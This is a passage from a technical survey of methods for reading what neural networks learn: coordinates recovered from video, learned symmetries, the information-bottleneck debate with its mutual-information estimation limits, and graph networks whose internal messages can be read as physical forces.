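A language model can also work on such problems using algebra. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the physicist Alex Lupsasca describes a calculation in which GPT-5 looked for symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. These symmetries help explain why black holes do not deform under a steady tidal pull. A technical paper already existed to compare the work with, so the calculation is better evidence that GPT-5 can do derivations than that it made a new discovery.

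### Finding coordinates in a video

All of these methods start from numbers or equations that already describe the relevant quantities, whereas a video has only pixels. In *Symbolic Pregression*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) tried to recover laws of motion from simulated videos of a rocket moving across a fixed background. The method's name refers to the step before symbolic regression, which is deciding which quantities the formula should relate.

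Each frame has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers. An encoder network compresses the frame into a few numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs the frame from them. A third network predicts the next set of compressed numbers from the previous two sets. Two sets are necessary because a single frame does not show how fast the rocket is moving.

If the three networks did only this, they could settle on almost any coordinates. Suppose that the encoder outputs the rocket's true position. Scrambling that position in a reversible way loses nothing, because the decoder can unscramble it, but it makes the law of motion horribly complicated. Udrescu and Tegmark therefore trained the networks to minimise

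$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\rm reconstruction}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\rm prediction}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\rm nonlinearity}+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\rm acceleration}.$$

The last two terms penalise complicated motion, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each penalty. No term penalises a complicated encoder, so if a lens distorts the video, the encoder and decoder can account for the distortion and leave the law of motion simple.

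At first the training got stuck. The encoder initially laid out the rocket's possible positions like a crumpled sheet, which could not unfold in two dimensions without passing through itself. That would have given two different pictures the same coordinates, which the reconstruction penalty discourages. Udrescu and Tegmark solved this with a result from knot theory, that a $d$-dimensional object cannot be knotted in a space of more than $\tfrac32(1+d)$ dimensions. For a two-dimensional sheet the limit is 4.5, so they gave the encoder five dimensions. After training, they kept the two directions that accounted for over 90% of the variation and discarded the rest.

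The method recovered undistorted coordinates from badly warped video of a rocket in a magnetic field. It also worked with up to ten smaller rockets added to each frame at random; the network learned to ignore them. AI Feynman then recovered the laws for all five kinds of motion from videos, apart from a small error in one constant.

The coordinates were still not unique, because stretching, shifting or rotating them keeps straight paths straight. Udrescu and Tegmark chose the coordinates that minimised the total description length of all five laws. For gravity alone, the shortest description would have used axes turned by 45°, which make one component of the acceleration zero, but those axes would have complicated the other laws. The best choice for all five was close to the ordinary horizontal and vertical axes.

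Here the researchers were able to read numbers from inside a network because they had built a narrow layer and trained it to hold simple coordinates. The result explains little about how the encoder finds the rocket among the pixels. The videos were also very simple, with one rigid object that never rotated. *Pixel2Phys* (2026) also tries to find the variables and the law together, and builds its laws from a library of candidate terms.

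### Which symmetries has a network learned?

Another group of methods studies an ordinary trained network itself, looking for changes to its input that leave its output the same.

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, find such changes without a list of candidates. They consider transformations that can be made as small as one likes, such as a rotation by a tiny angle. A small transformation moves an input $x$ to $x+t\,hx$, where $t$ is a small number and $h$ is a matrix called the generator. The output $F$ stays the same, to a first approximation, if

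$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,h_{ij}\,x_j=0.$$

The network's gradient comes from calculus and $x$ comes from the data, so the only unknowns are the entries of $h$. Each data point gives one linear equation in these entries.

Suppose that a network has learned the function $F=x_1^2+x_2^2-1$, which is zero on a circle. After dividing by 2, the equation is

$$h_{11}x_1^2+(h_{12}+h_{21})\,x_1x_2+h_{22}x_2^2=0.$$

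The point $(1,0)$ gives $h_{11}=0$, and $(0,1)$ gives $h_{22}=0$. Any other point on the circle then gives $h_{12}=-h_{21}$. The only matrices left are multiples of

$$h=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which generates rotations. A real network satisfies the equations only approximately, so LieGG looks for the matrices that come closest. How close they come measures how well the network respects the symmetry.

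On an artificial problem with rotational symmetry in five dimensions, LieGG recovered the correct generators from a trained network. The network learned the right symmetry even from a small training set, but respected it more exactly when trained on a larger one.

Moskalev's team then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits rotated by random angles. An image has too many pixels for LieGG to consider every possible matrix, so the team allowed only transformations of the picture plane, which have four unknowns. LieGG found rotation in both a two-layer and a six-layer network, though the smaller network's version also included some stretching and shearing. Rotating a digit still changed both networks' outputs somewhat. Across networks of different shapes, those that followed their learned symmetry less closely tended to be less accurate. The correlation was moderate (−0.49), however,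 and some equally accurate networks had different symmetries.

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) choose a transformation, such as a shift or rotation, rather than search for one. They then measure how fast the network's output changes as the transformation begins. For a classifier, whose output should not change at all, this rate is the left side of LieGG's equation with $h$ already known. Inside the network, a layer's output should often move with the picture, so they transform the layer's input, undo the transformation on its output, and measure how fast the result changes. The average squared rate of change, divided by the number of outputs, is the local equivariance error.

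Because it is a derivative, the error obeys the chain rule. For a layer $h$ followed by a layer $f$,

$$\mathcal L(f\circ h)(x)=(\mathcal L f)(h(x))+df\,(\mathcal L h)(x),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the rate of change under the transformation and $df$ describes how $f$ magnifies small changes in its input. The total error is therefore a sum of contributions from the layers, and a researcher can see which ones break the symmetry.

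Gruver and colleagues measured how well 410 image classifiers handle shifts of a picture. They found no significant difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers of the same accuracy, even though convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over a picture and vision transformers have no such rule built in. More accurate networks of both kinds handled shifts better. Larger networks, more data and better training often reduced the error in handling shifts more than a design change intended to reduce it.

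They trace much of the error to aliasing, which happens when a grid of pixels is too coarse for the detail in a picture. Six stripes across eight pixels look like two, and when the real stripes move right, the two false ones move left. Layers that shrink an image cause aliasing directly. Simple nonlinear operations, which both kinds of network use, cause it by creating detail too fine for the grid.

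Networks can learn a symmetry well without having it built in. A vision transformer that Gruver's team trained further on rotated digits misclassified 1.14% of such digits, fewer than several networks designed for rotation, though the best of those had an error rate of only 0.68%. But learned symmetries are weaker away from the training data. When images were shifted, the classifiers' outputs changed more for new photographs than for the ones they had trained on, and more still for medical images. So, unlike a law of physics, a network's function may have a symmetry only in the region of familiar data where it was measured.

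When applied to a whole network, both measures describe the function it computes but not how it computes it. They could not distinguish a classifier that computes features independent of angle from one that keeps a separate detector for every angle. Measuring each layer reveals more about the mechanism. When Moskalev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network in different ways, the last two layers had nearly the same symmetries, while the earlier layers differed. Networks can therefore have the same symmetry at the output but produce it through different internal computations.

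*Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the error measure to another transformation, testing whether a network behaves consistently when the number of measurements per second in a signal changes. Both methods are harder to apply to language, because a picture can shift by a hundredth of a pixel but there is no comparably small step from one word to another. A researcher would have to work out what the transformation means for the numbers that represent words inside the network, then apply it to those numbers.

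## What does mutual information reveal about what a network keeps and discards?

A network that recognises a cat anywhere in a picture has an output with no information about the cat's position. A symmetry test can detect this kind of loss, but only for a change someone can describe in advance, such as a shift or a rotation. Mutual information seems to offer a more general measure, because in principle it counts all the bits a layer retains about the input, whatever they describe. Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem built a theory of deep learning on this idea. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether researchers had measured the bits correctly.

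### The information bottleneck

A photograph of a cat also contains information about the lighting, the furniture and the camera. Someone who only wants to know whether it shows a cat can throw most of this away. Call the input $X$, the correct answer $Y$ and the activations of some layer $T$. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, defines the best $T$ as the one that minimises

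$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y),$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information. The first term is the cost of keeping information about the input, and the second is the reward for keeping information about the answer. The number $\beta$ sets how many bits of input one bit about the answer is worth.

Suppose $X$ is a whole number from 1 to 8, with all eight equally likely, and $Y$ is whether it is greater than 4. Let $\beta=2$. A layer that copies the number keeps 3 bits about $X$ and 1 bit about $Y$, so it scores $3-2=1$. A layer that records only whether the number is greater than 4 keeps 1 bit about each and scores $-1$, the lowest and best possible score. A layer that records only whether the number is even keeps 1 bit about $X$ and none about $Y$, so it scores 1.

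The theory also uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing cannot add information about the original. A photocopy of a photocopy can't restore details that the first copy lost. If each layer of a network depends only on the layer before it, then

$$H(X)\ge I(X;T_1)\ge I(X;T_2)\ge\cdots$$

and

$$I(X;Y)\ge I(T_1;Y)\ge I(T_2;Y)\ge\cdots,$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy of the input. Later layers can therefore only lose information, and a good network loses what is irrelevant. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed plotting each layer as a point, with its information about the input on one axis and its information about the answer on the other. They called this the information plane. When the probabilities of all inputs and answers are known, one can also calculate the best achievable trade-off and draw it as a curve on the same plot.

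### Two phases of training

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed the layers of small networks across this plane during training. In their artificial task, each input was 12 binary digits representing 12 points on a sphere, and the yes-or-no answer stayed the same when the sphere was rotated. All $2^{12}=4{,}096$ patterns are equally likely, so the input has an entropy of 12 bits. About 0.99 bits of this is information about the answer. If patterns that are rotations of each other are grouped together, there are 64 groups. A network that kept only the group would need at most 6 bits and would lose no information about the answer.

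The main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each neuron applied a nonlinear activation function called tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins, noted which bin each neuron's output fell into for each of the 4,096 patterns, and calculated the mutual information from the binned values.

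Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting points, and all of them went through two similar phases. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the answer. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, the layers lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression. They reported that the layers ended up very close to the best achievable trade-off between keeping information about the answer and discarding information about the input.

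Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby traced compression to the randomness of training. Networks usually learn from small random batches of examples, and each batch changes the weights slightly differently. Early in training these changes are mostly similar. After about 350 epochs in their experiments, the differences outweighed the similarities, and the weights began to wander almost at random among values that kept the error low. They argued that this wandering erases information the network doesn't need for the answer. They believed compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting", meaning that it largely explained why networks do well on new examples instead of memorising quirks of the old ones.

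If this were right, two numbers per layer would summarise what a network had learned, which would be a simple description but one quite unlike a formula. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby even suggested that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless, because a huge number of different networks end up at nearly the same points in the information plane.

In their own experiments, compression also removed information about the answer when networks were trained on only 5% of the patterns. They noted that this looked very much like overfitting, which compression was supposed to prevent.

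### The same experiment with other activation functions

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with the original code and found the same two phases. Replacing tanh with ReLU, the more common operation that sets negative values to zero, removed the compression phase, and the ReLU layers kept gaining information about the input throughout training. The same contrast between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks that classified handwritten digits, and with two other ways of estimating mutual information.

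We can see why with a single neuron. Suppose its input follows a bell curve and its output is $\tanh(wx)$, sorted into 30 bins. When the weight $w$ is small, the outputs cluster around zero and occupy few bins. As $w$ grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When $w$ is very large, almost all the outputs are close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins, so the measured information drops to about 1 bit. Training usually makes weights larger, so the measured information first rises and then falls. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the other half spread over more and more bins as $w$ grows, so the measured information doesn't fall.

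Saxe and colleagues also tested the supposed link between compression and performance on new data. They used linear networks because they could calculate the information in these exactly by assuming a fixed amount of noise. None of the linear networks compressed, yet some did well on new examples and others overfitted badly. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns did compress, but still overfitted somewhat.

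Saxe and colleagues tested whether randomness causes compression by training networks on the whole data set at every step, which removes the differences between batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as they had when trained on batches. Saxe and colleagues also objected to the theory behind the claim. Random wandering during training makes the final weights hard to predict, but each trained network has only one set of weights, so uncertainty about which weights a run will produce doesn't imply uncertainty about which input produced a given activation.

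The results supported part of the original intuition. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. This happened while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, with no separate compression phase, and the network's total information about the input did not fall.

### Tishby's side

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby pointed out in their 2017 paper that, without noise, mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one, because shuffling the inputs leaves it unchanged. They therefore treated the outputs of the S-shaped functions as probabilities. On this view, measuring a neuron's output coarsely is a reasonable way to estimate what it conveys.

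They also rejected the way Saxe's team had estimated mutual information, according to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022). That paper used a different approximation and again found a fitting phase followed by compression. In tutorial slides from September, after the conference version of the Saxe paper had appeared, Tishby (2018) still held that layers converge to the bottleneck's optimum and that the randomness of training drives compression.

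A better estimator for ReLU networks might have resolved the objection about activation functions, but tanh networks would still have compressed when trained without random batches, the proposed cause of compression. Later studies did not settle when compression occurs. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists conflicting results and cites a 2022 review by Geiger, which found that the choice of estimator strongly affects them.

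### Twelve bits from start to finish

There is a more basic problem with the original measurements. Mutual information can be written as

$$I(X;T)=H(X)-H(X\mid T),$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's activations are known. If each of the 4,096 patterns produces different activations, someone who knew the activations exactly could work out the pattern, and no uncertainty would remain. The layer would then hold exactly 12 bits.

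In a tanh network, this is almost always the case. Because tanh is always increasing, it never gives two different numbers the same output, and only for very special weights would two patterns coincide. Even a layer with two neurons can keep all 4,096 patterns apart, because each output is a real number with endless decimals. The layer holds 12 bits before training, during training and afterwards. (ReLU can lose information outright, since it turns every negative number into zero.)

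The apparent changes come from the bins. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, outputs of 0.91 and 0.93 count as the same value, although the next layer receives two different numbers. If training pushes many outputs towards 1, more of them share a bin, so the calculated information falls. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's rounding, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. It fell only in the smallest layers at the top of the tanh network, near the end, when some outputs were so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded them to the same number.

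For inputs that vary continuously, the true mutual information is generally infinite, so researchers have to add bins or noise to get a finite answer. That answer then depends on details that have no effect on what the network does. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, dividing the first weight by ten and multiplying the second by ten leaves the output unchanged. But if the input follows a bell curve and a researcher measures both versions by adding noise as large as the original network's signal between the two steps, the intermediate value carries 0.5 bits about the input in the original network and about 0.007 bits in the rescaled one. Two networks that compute the same function, and so perform equally well on new data, can therefore have very different measured compression.

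### Putting the noise inside the network

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues made the noise part of the network instead of adding it only for the analysis. They added a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and use. If two activations differ by less than the noise, the noise largely hides the difference from the next layer. The network itself therefore loses information, and the amount depends on its weights.

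A little noise barely affected a network that recognizes handwritten digits. It made an average of 50 mistakes without noise, 50 with noise of 0.05 and 51 with noise of 0.1, and its internal activations stayed similar. With noise of 0.5, it made about 2,200 mistakes.

Goldfeld and colleagues trained a noisy version of the original tanh network and found that compression can be real, and that it happens because the activations for different inputs move together into clusters. Their simplest example is a single neuron with four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, which has to separate the 3 from the rest. At first its weight is zero, so all four inputs give the same output and the neuron carries no information. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and the information rises toward the 2 bits that four easily distinguished outputs carry. Later, tanh squeezes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1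 together near −1. Once the noise hides the differences between them, the neuron's output shows only whether the input was 3, which is about 0.81 bits of information.

The larger network behaved the same way. In its fifth layer, information rose while the activations spread out, then fell once they began to form clusters, mostly of inputs with the same answer. In a network without noise, the binned measurement also tracks this clustering, because clustered activations occupy fewer bins. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had observed real clustering but misidentified it as compression.

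They also disagreed with part of Saxe and colleagues' explanation. A noisy linear network formed clusters and lost information on the original task too, so the flat ends of tanh cannot be the only cause. Saxe and colleagues had trained their linear networks on data in which every direction of the input was equally informative, and had acknowledged that real data might behave differently.

Goldfeld and colleagues' results don't support the claim that compression explains good performance on new data. They trained another copy of the tanh network with a rule that kept its weights from growing in the usual way. Clustering and compression almost disappeared, yet the network classified 98% of new examples correctly, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. The test loss, which measures confidence as well as correctness, began to rise in the compressing network after about 3,200 epochs,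 while compression continued, but didn't rise in the other network. This is only one small task, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a network must compress to do well.

The method also needs many samples, and the number grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. Even for this small network, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) would take four billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used four million, after checking that more made no visible difference. Binning failed too in a larger digit network, where even with two bins per neuron, almost every one of 10,000 images landed in a different combination of bins. To see clustering there, the researchers had to look at individual neurons or at the distances between activations.

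### How many bits can a sample certify?

The difficulty isn't specific to one estimator. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a limit on every method that uses samples to guarantee a minimum amount of mutual information without assuming anything about the data.

The reason resembles the birthday problem, in which a small group of people is surprisingly likely to include two with the same birthday. Suppose a million samples contain no repeated value. The source could have $10^{30}$ equally likely values, for an entropy of about 100 bits, or only $10^{13}$, for about 43 bits, because a million draws would probably contain no repeats in either case. A method guaranteed not to overstate the entropy has to allow for the smaller number. The same applies to mutual information, because two variables cannot share more information than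 either of them contains.

For a method that is right at least 99% of the time, McAllester and Stratos proved that the guaranteed minimum from $N$ samples will almost never exceed

$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

For a million samples, that limit is about 47 bits. They also derived a tighter limit of $\ln N$, or about 20 bits for the same sample size, for a somewhat artificial case in which the method is given the exact joint distribution of the two variables but has to estimate each variable's separate distribution from samples. Both limits grow only with the logarithm of the sample size, so more data helps very little. By the general formula, guaranteeing 100 bits would take about $10^{14}$ samples.

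The limit does not affect the original 12-digit task, because all 4,096 patterns and their probabilities are known. It also does not rule out good estimates that come without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies separately and subtracting them. The resulting estimates were realistic in their tests, but they can be too high or too low. They also found an error in a published proof that a popular neural-network estimator needs relatively few samples.

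Small samples can make estimates inaccurate well below these limits. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so the layers can really lose information and nobody has to choose bins. The simplest estimate of entropy treats the frequencies in the sample as the true probabilities. With 1,000 samples of random binary strings, this estimate began to fall short of the true entropy at about eight digits and levelled off at $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. A layer of 20 such neurons could hold up to 20 bits, but the estimate from 1,000 samples could not exceed about 10.

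### A trade-off that can be computed

Tegmark and Wu (2019), in *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks*, avoid estimating information in a many-dimensional layer by considering only tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. They want to compress the picture $X$ into a label $Z$ that keeps as much information as possible about the animal for a given number of stored bits, $H(Z)$. The best choices form a Pareto frontier like the one AI Feynman 2.0 uses for formulas, but with bits stored in place of formula length.

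They begin by replacing each picture with a single number $W$, the probability that it shows a cat. They prove that this loses nothing relevant:

$$I(W;Y)=I(X;Y).$$

Two pictures with the same probability of showing a cat may look completely different, but the differences give no further information about which animal each one shows.

The exact value of $W$ has endless decimals, so it has to be rounded into groups to be stored in a finite number of bits. There are vast numbers of ways to do this, but Tegmark and Wu prove that in the best groupings, each group is an unbroken range of values. If one group contained pictures with cat probabilities of 10% and 90%, while another contained pictures at 50%, swapping some pictures between them could make the groups more distinct without changing their sizes. A computer therefore only has to decide where to place the boundaries.

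They applied this to cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and used a trained network to estimate $W$. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, a perfect classifier would provide 1 bit about the animal. The network's probabilities provided about 0.697 bits. Reducing each probability to the network's best guess, "cat" or "dog", kept 0.570 bits, or 82% of that. Sorting the probabilities into five groups, ranging from almost certainly a dog to almost certainly a cat, kept 0.688 bits, or 99%. Storing which group a picture belongs to takes about 1.95 bits, based on Tegmark and Wu's figures for the group sizes, compared with 1 bit for the best guess.

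When a network reports only its best guess, most of the information lost is its degree of certainty. Even a classifier that is right 99% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, provides only 0.92 bits if it reports just its guess. Tegmark and Wu suggest that doctors could use the same method to sort scans of possible tumours into five levels of risk and lose almost no relevant information.

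The frontier's shape also explains why earlier methods had trouble tracing it. It consists of arcs that sag between corners, and each corner is the best result for a particular number of groups. A method that minimises a weighted sum of the two quantities, as the bottleneck formula does, finds the corners but misses the arcs between them. On a test problem with a known solution, the standard method found six points, most of them slightly below the true frontier, while Tegmark and Wu's method found the whole curve.

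The calculation is exact only if $W$ is, and a trained network only approximates the true probability. The networks for CIFAR-10 were overconfident, although Tegmark and Wu could correct for this. The pictures may also contain more information about the animal than the network can find. Encrypting them, for example, would preserve all the information, but a network could extract almost none of it. This network extracted 0.697 bits, so the true amount lies between that and 1 bit. With more than two answers, $W$ becomes a list of probabilities, and Tegmark and Wu left grouping such lists for later work.

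The method also works only on a network's final output, where the calculation is manageable because all the relevant information fits into one number. It finds the best way to summarise that output, but it doesn't show what the hidden layers keep.

### Information measures in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer represents every token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. OLMo2 32B, for example, has 64 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token. Researchers can't directly measure the mutual information between such vectors and a whole passage of text, so they measure something simpler.

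*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information different parts of a model's computation share, to look for signs that the model plans ahead. It converts vectors into a small set of codes and counts how often the codes occur together. Because coarse codes discard much of the detail, the study compares the estimates with one another rather than relying on their absolute size.

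*FlowNIB* (2025) introduces an estimator to place the layers of language models on the information plane. It reports higher information in models that read the text on both sides of a word than in models that read only the text before it. The paper proves that the estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows without limit. This is compatible with McAllester and Stratos's result, which concerns what a method can guarantee from a limited sample.

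A third group of studies measures how widely a model's vectors spread. *Layer by Layer* (2025) uses matrix-based entropy, which needs no bins. A computer finds the main directions along which the vectors for a text lie, and works out the share $p_i$ of their total squared length that falls along each one. In its most familiar form, the entropy is

$$-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

The measure is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line and 3 bits if they spread equally over eight directions. It can be computed without correct answers and isn't an estimate of mutual information with the input. In many language models it falls sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. *Layer by Layer* associates this dip with the vectors that work best when another program uses them to compare or classify texts.

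Low entropy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has discarded much of the text. For example, 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a matrix-based entropy of about 6.6 bits. Adding a vector that is 100 times as long and perpendicular to the rest reduces the entropy to about 0.15 bits, even though the first 100 vectors are unchanged. Something similar seems to happen in real models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examined six models and found that the valley appears together with a very long vector for the marker at the start of the text. This marker also receives a large share of the model's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.

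The link to usefulness is also uncertain. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same dip in entropy about halfway through the layers, but the best vectors were not at its lowest point. Models separated texts cleanly by meaning rather than by shared words only in later layers, after the entropy had begun to rise again.

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) return to Tishby's two phases. They argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression, like turning a recording into an MP3 file that leaves out sounds people can't hear. They followed OLMo2 models of three sizes through training. For each token, they measured how much its vector reveals about the text up to that point, which they call complexity, and about the text that follows, which they call expressivity.

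The method is a "soft" form of binning. For each layer, it picks 100 random directions and compares every vector with all of them. It divides a total weight of 1 per vector among the directions, giving most to those the vector points towards most closely. Averaging these weights over many vectors gives a probability for each direction, and the method calculates an entropy from these probabilities. It then repeats the calculation using only the vectors for one token at a time. The average drop in entropy is the mutual information between vectors and tokens. Ordinary binning with 50 bins per number would have needed about 50 times as much memory.

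Conklin and colleagues used 10,000 samples of web text and found two phases in the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Complexity and expressivity first rose together. Then, as the models' predictions began improving more slowly, complexity fell and the ratio of expressivity to complexity moved towards 1. The pattern also held with 50 directions instead of 100 and with other kinds of text. The model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but did not compress successfully in the second.

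They also compared 47 finished models from six families. Those with a higher ratio of expressivity to complexity tended to do better across six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. Performance correlated more strongly (0.76) with how much information a model's vectors contained about which of two answers people had preferred. The ratio did not predict how well models followed precise instructions (correlation of 0.07).

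Conklin and colleagues describe the larger models as approaching "optimal compression", but their evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. They could not compute the best achievable trade-off for real text, so they used the line on which complexity equals expressivity, and they acknowledge that the true optimum may lie below it. The data processing inequality also doesn't prevent expressivity from exceeding complexity as they measured it. It guarantees that a vector can't contain more information about the following text than about everything the model has read, but they could only measure information about the last one to four tokens, and a vector can also contain information from earlier text that helps predict what comes next. Some of their four-token estimates did appear to cross the line, which they attribute to sparse data.

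The entropy estimates are meant only for consistent comparisons on the same sample of text, not as measurements of the true entropy of a model's vectors. The soft bins, like the original 30 bins, are not part of the network. They depend only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths, so a fall in complexity means that vectors for different tokens have become harder to tell apart by direction. This is close to the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues identified.

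The effect of size is less clear in other models. In the Pythia family, which trained on less than a tenth as much text as OLMo2, the model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed late in training, while the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information at the end. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger model had not trained for long enough. If so, compression depends on how much text a model trains on relative to its size. The correlation between compression and benchmark scores doesn't show whether compression makes models better or whether longer and better training produces both.

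## Can a network be built so that its formula can be read off?

When a physicist writes a function as a sum of waves, every number in the sum describes the height, frequency or shift of one wave. Ruehle (2025), in *Recent developments at the intersection of AI and theoretical physics*, uses this comparison to explain that neural networks are hard to read because a person can learn almost nothing from a single weight. AI Feynman avoids the problem by treating the network as a source of function values. Other researchers have tried to design networks whose parts correspond to the parts of a formula.

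### A network that passes forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, built a network for systems of particles so that its formula could be read off. Their graph network combines two ordinary networks. The first takes the properties of a pair of particles, such as their masses and positions, and outputs a short list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives. The second network takes this total and the particle's own properties, and predicts the particle's acceleration. In Newton's mechanics, the message would be a force, the total would be the net force, and the second network would divide the net force by the particle's mass.

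Training rewards only accurate accelerations, so the messages could be anything. Cranmer and colleagues argue that they have to be forces if they are short enough. Suppose that the predictions are perfect for any number of particles, and ignore mass. With one neighbour, the second network $\phi$ has to turn the message $e_1$ into the force $f_1$. With two neighbours, it has to turn $e_1+e_2$ into $f_1+f_2$, which means that

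$$\phi(e_1+e_2)=\phi(e_1)+\phi(e_2).$$

A network with this property can only transform a message linearly, for example by rotating or stretching it. If messages have as many components as forces do, $\phi$ is normally reversible, so each message is a rotated or stretched copy of a force. With 100 components the argument fails, because many different messages can produce the same force.

The team simulated four or eight particles in two and three dimensions and compared three versions of the network. The first had messages of 100 numbers, and the second had messages of only two or three, to match the number of dimensions. The third also had 100 but was penalized for large values, which pushed the unneeded numbers towards zero. All three predicted accelerations about equally well. The messages in the first version had almost no linear relationship to the true forces ($R^2$ of at most 0.036),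 while in the second version $R^2$ was at least 0.947.

Cranmer and colleagues then ran a formula search on the component of the message that varied most. For gravity in three dimensions it returned

$$\frac{0.021\,m_2\Delta x-0.077\,m_2\Delta y}{r^3},$$

where $m_2$ is the mass of the particle that pulls, $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the separations along two axes, and $r$ is the distance. This is the inverse-square law measured along one slanted direction. The mass of the particle being pulled is missing, so this message is an acceleration, and the division by mass has already happened in the first network.

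In a controlled test with four force laws, each in two and three dimensions, the search recovered the right law in all eight cases from the version with short messages, in six from the version with the penalty, and in none from the unrestricted version. An accurate network can therefore be useless for finding the formula unless it is forced to store its results compactly.

### Why splitting the network makes the search possible

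Suppose the true relationship has the form $z=f\big(\sum_j g(x_j)\big)$, where each $x_j$ describes one object. If there are $10^9$ candidate formulas for $f$ and $10^9$ for $g$, searching for both together means testing $10^{18}$ pairs. A trained graph network supplies inputs and outputs for each part, so a program can search for $f$ and $g$ separately, which takes $2\times10^9$ trials. At a million trials per second, the joint search would take 32,000 years and the separate searches about half an hour. When Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the raw data for six particles without splitting the problem, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted badly.

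AI Feynman also divides problems, but it has to find the divisions by testing, whereas a researcher using a graph network has to know in advance that the answer is a sum of contributions from pairs.

The method was also tried where nobody knew the answer. Dark matter gathers into clumps called halos, and the team used a simulation with 215,854 of them to predict how far the density at each halo exceeds the average. The network with the penalty used only one of its 100 message components. The search gave

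$$\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,r_{ij})^{C_7}},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the excess density, $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos and the $C$s are fitted constants. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, which added up the masses within a fixed radius.

The new formula is closer to the old one than it looks. The fitted value of $C_7$ is about 20, which makes a neighbour's contribution nearly constant up to a certain distance and nearly zero beyond it, so the fit in effect sets a cutoff radius. The contribution falls from 99% of its full value at 20% below that radius to 2% at 20% above it.

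### What the formula says about the network

Cranmer and colleagues decline to say in general when the extraction will succeed, and their results show that a formula can disagree with the network it came from. They repeated the dark-matter experiment without the fifth of the halos in the densest places, and the search found the same form of equation. On the halos used for training, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the dense halos, which were used to fit neither, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089.

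This is useful to an astronomer, but a formula that described the network exactly would have failed where the network did. The researchers had also refitted the constants to the simulation instead of to the network. The equation is therefore better understood as a theory of the data, found with the network's help, than as a description of the network. The match between messages and forces is stronger evidence about the network's mechanism because it concerns a quantity inside the network, but it doesn't show how two layers of 300 neurons compute each message.

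Cranmer later developed PySR, the open-source program that did best in Matsubara and colleagues' tests. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI*, Cranmer says PySR translates a network's behaviour into an equation that scientists can read, and that its main drawback is the enormous amount of computing it needs. PySR fits its formula only to the inputs and outputs it is given, so the formula can explain a whole network, one part of it or just the data, depending on where the user takes those numbers from.

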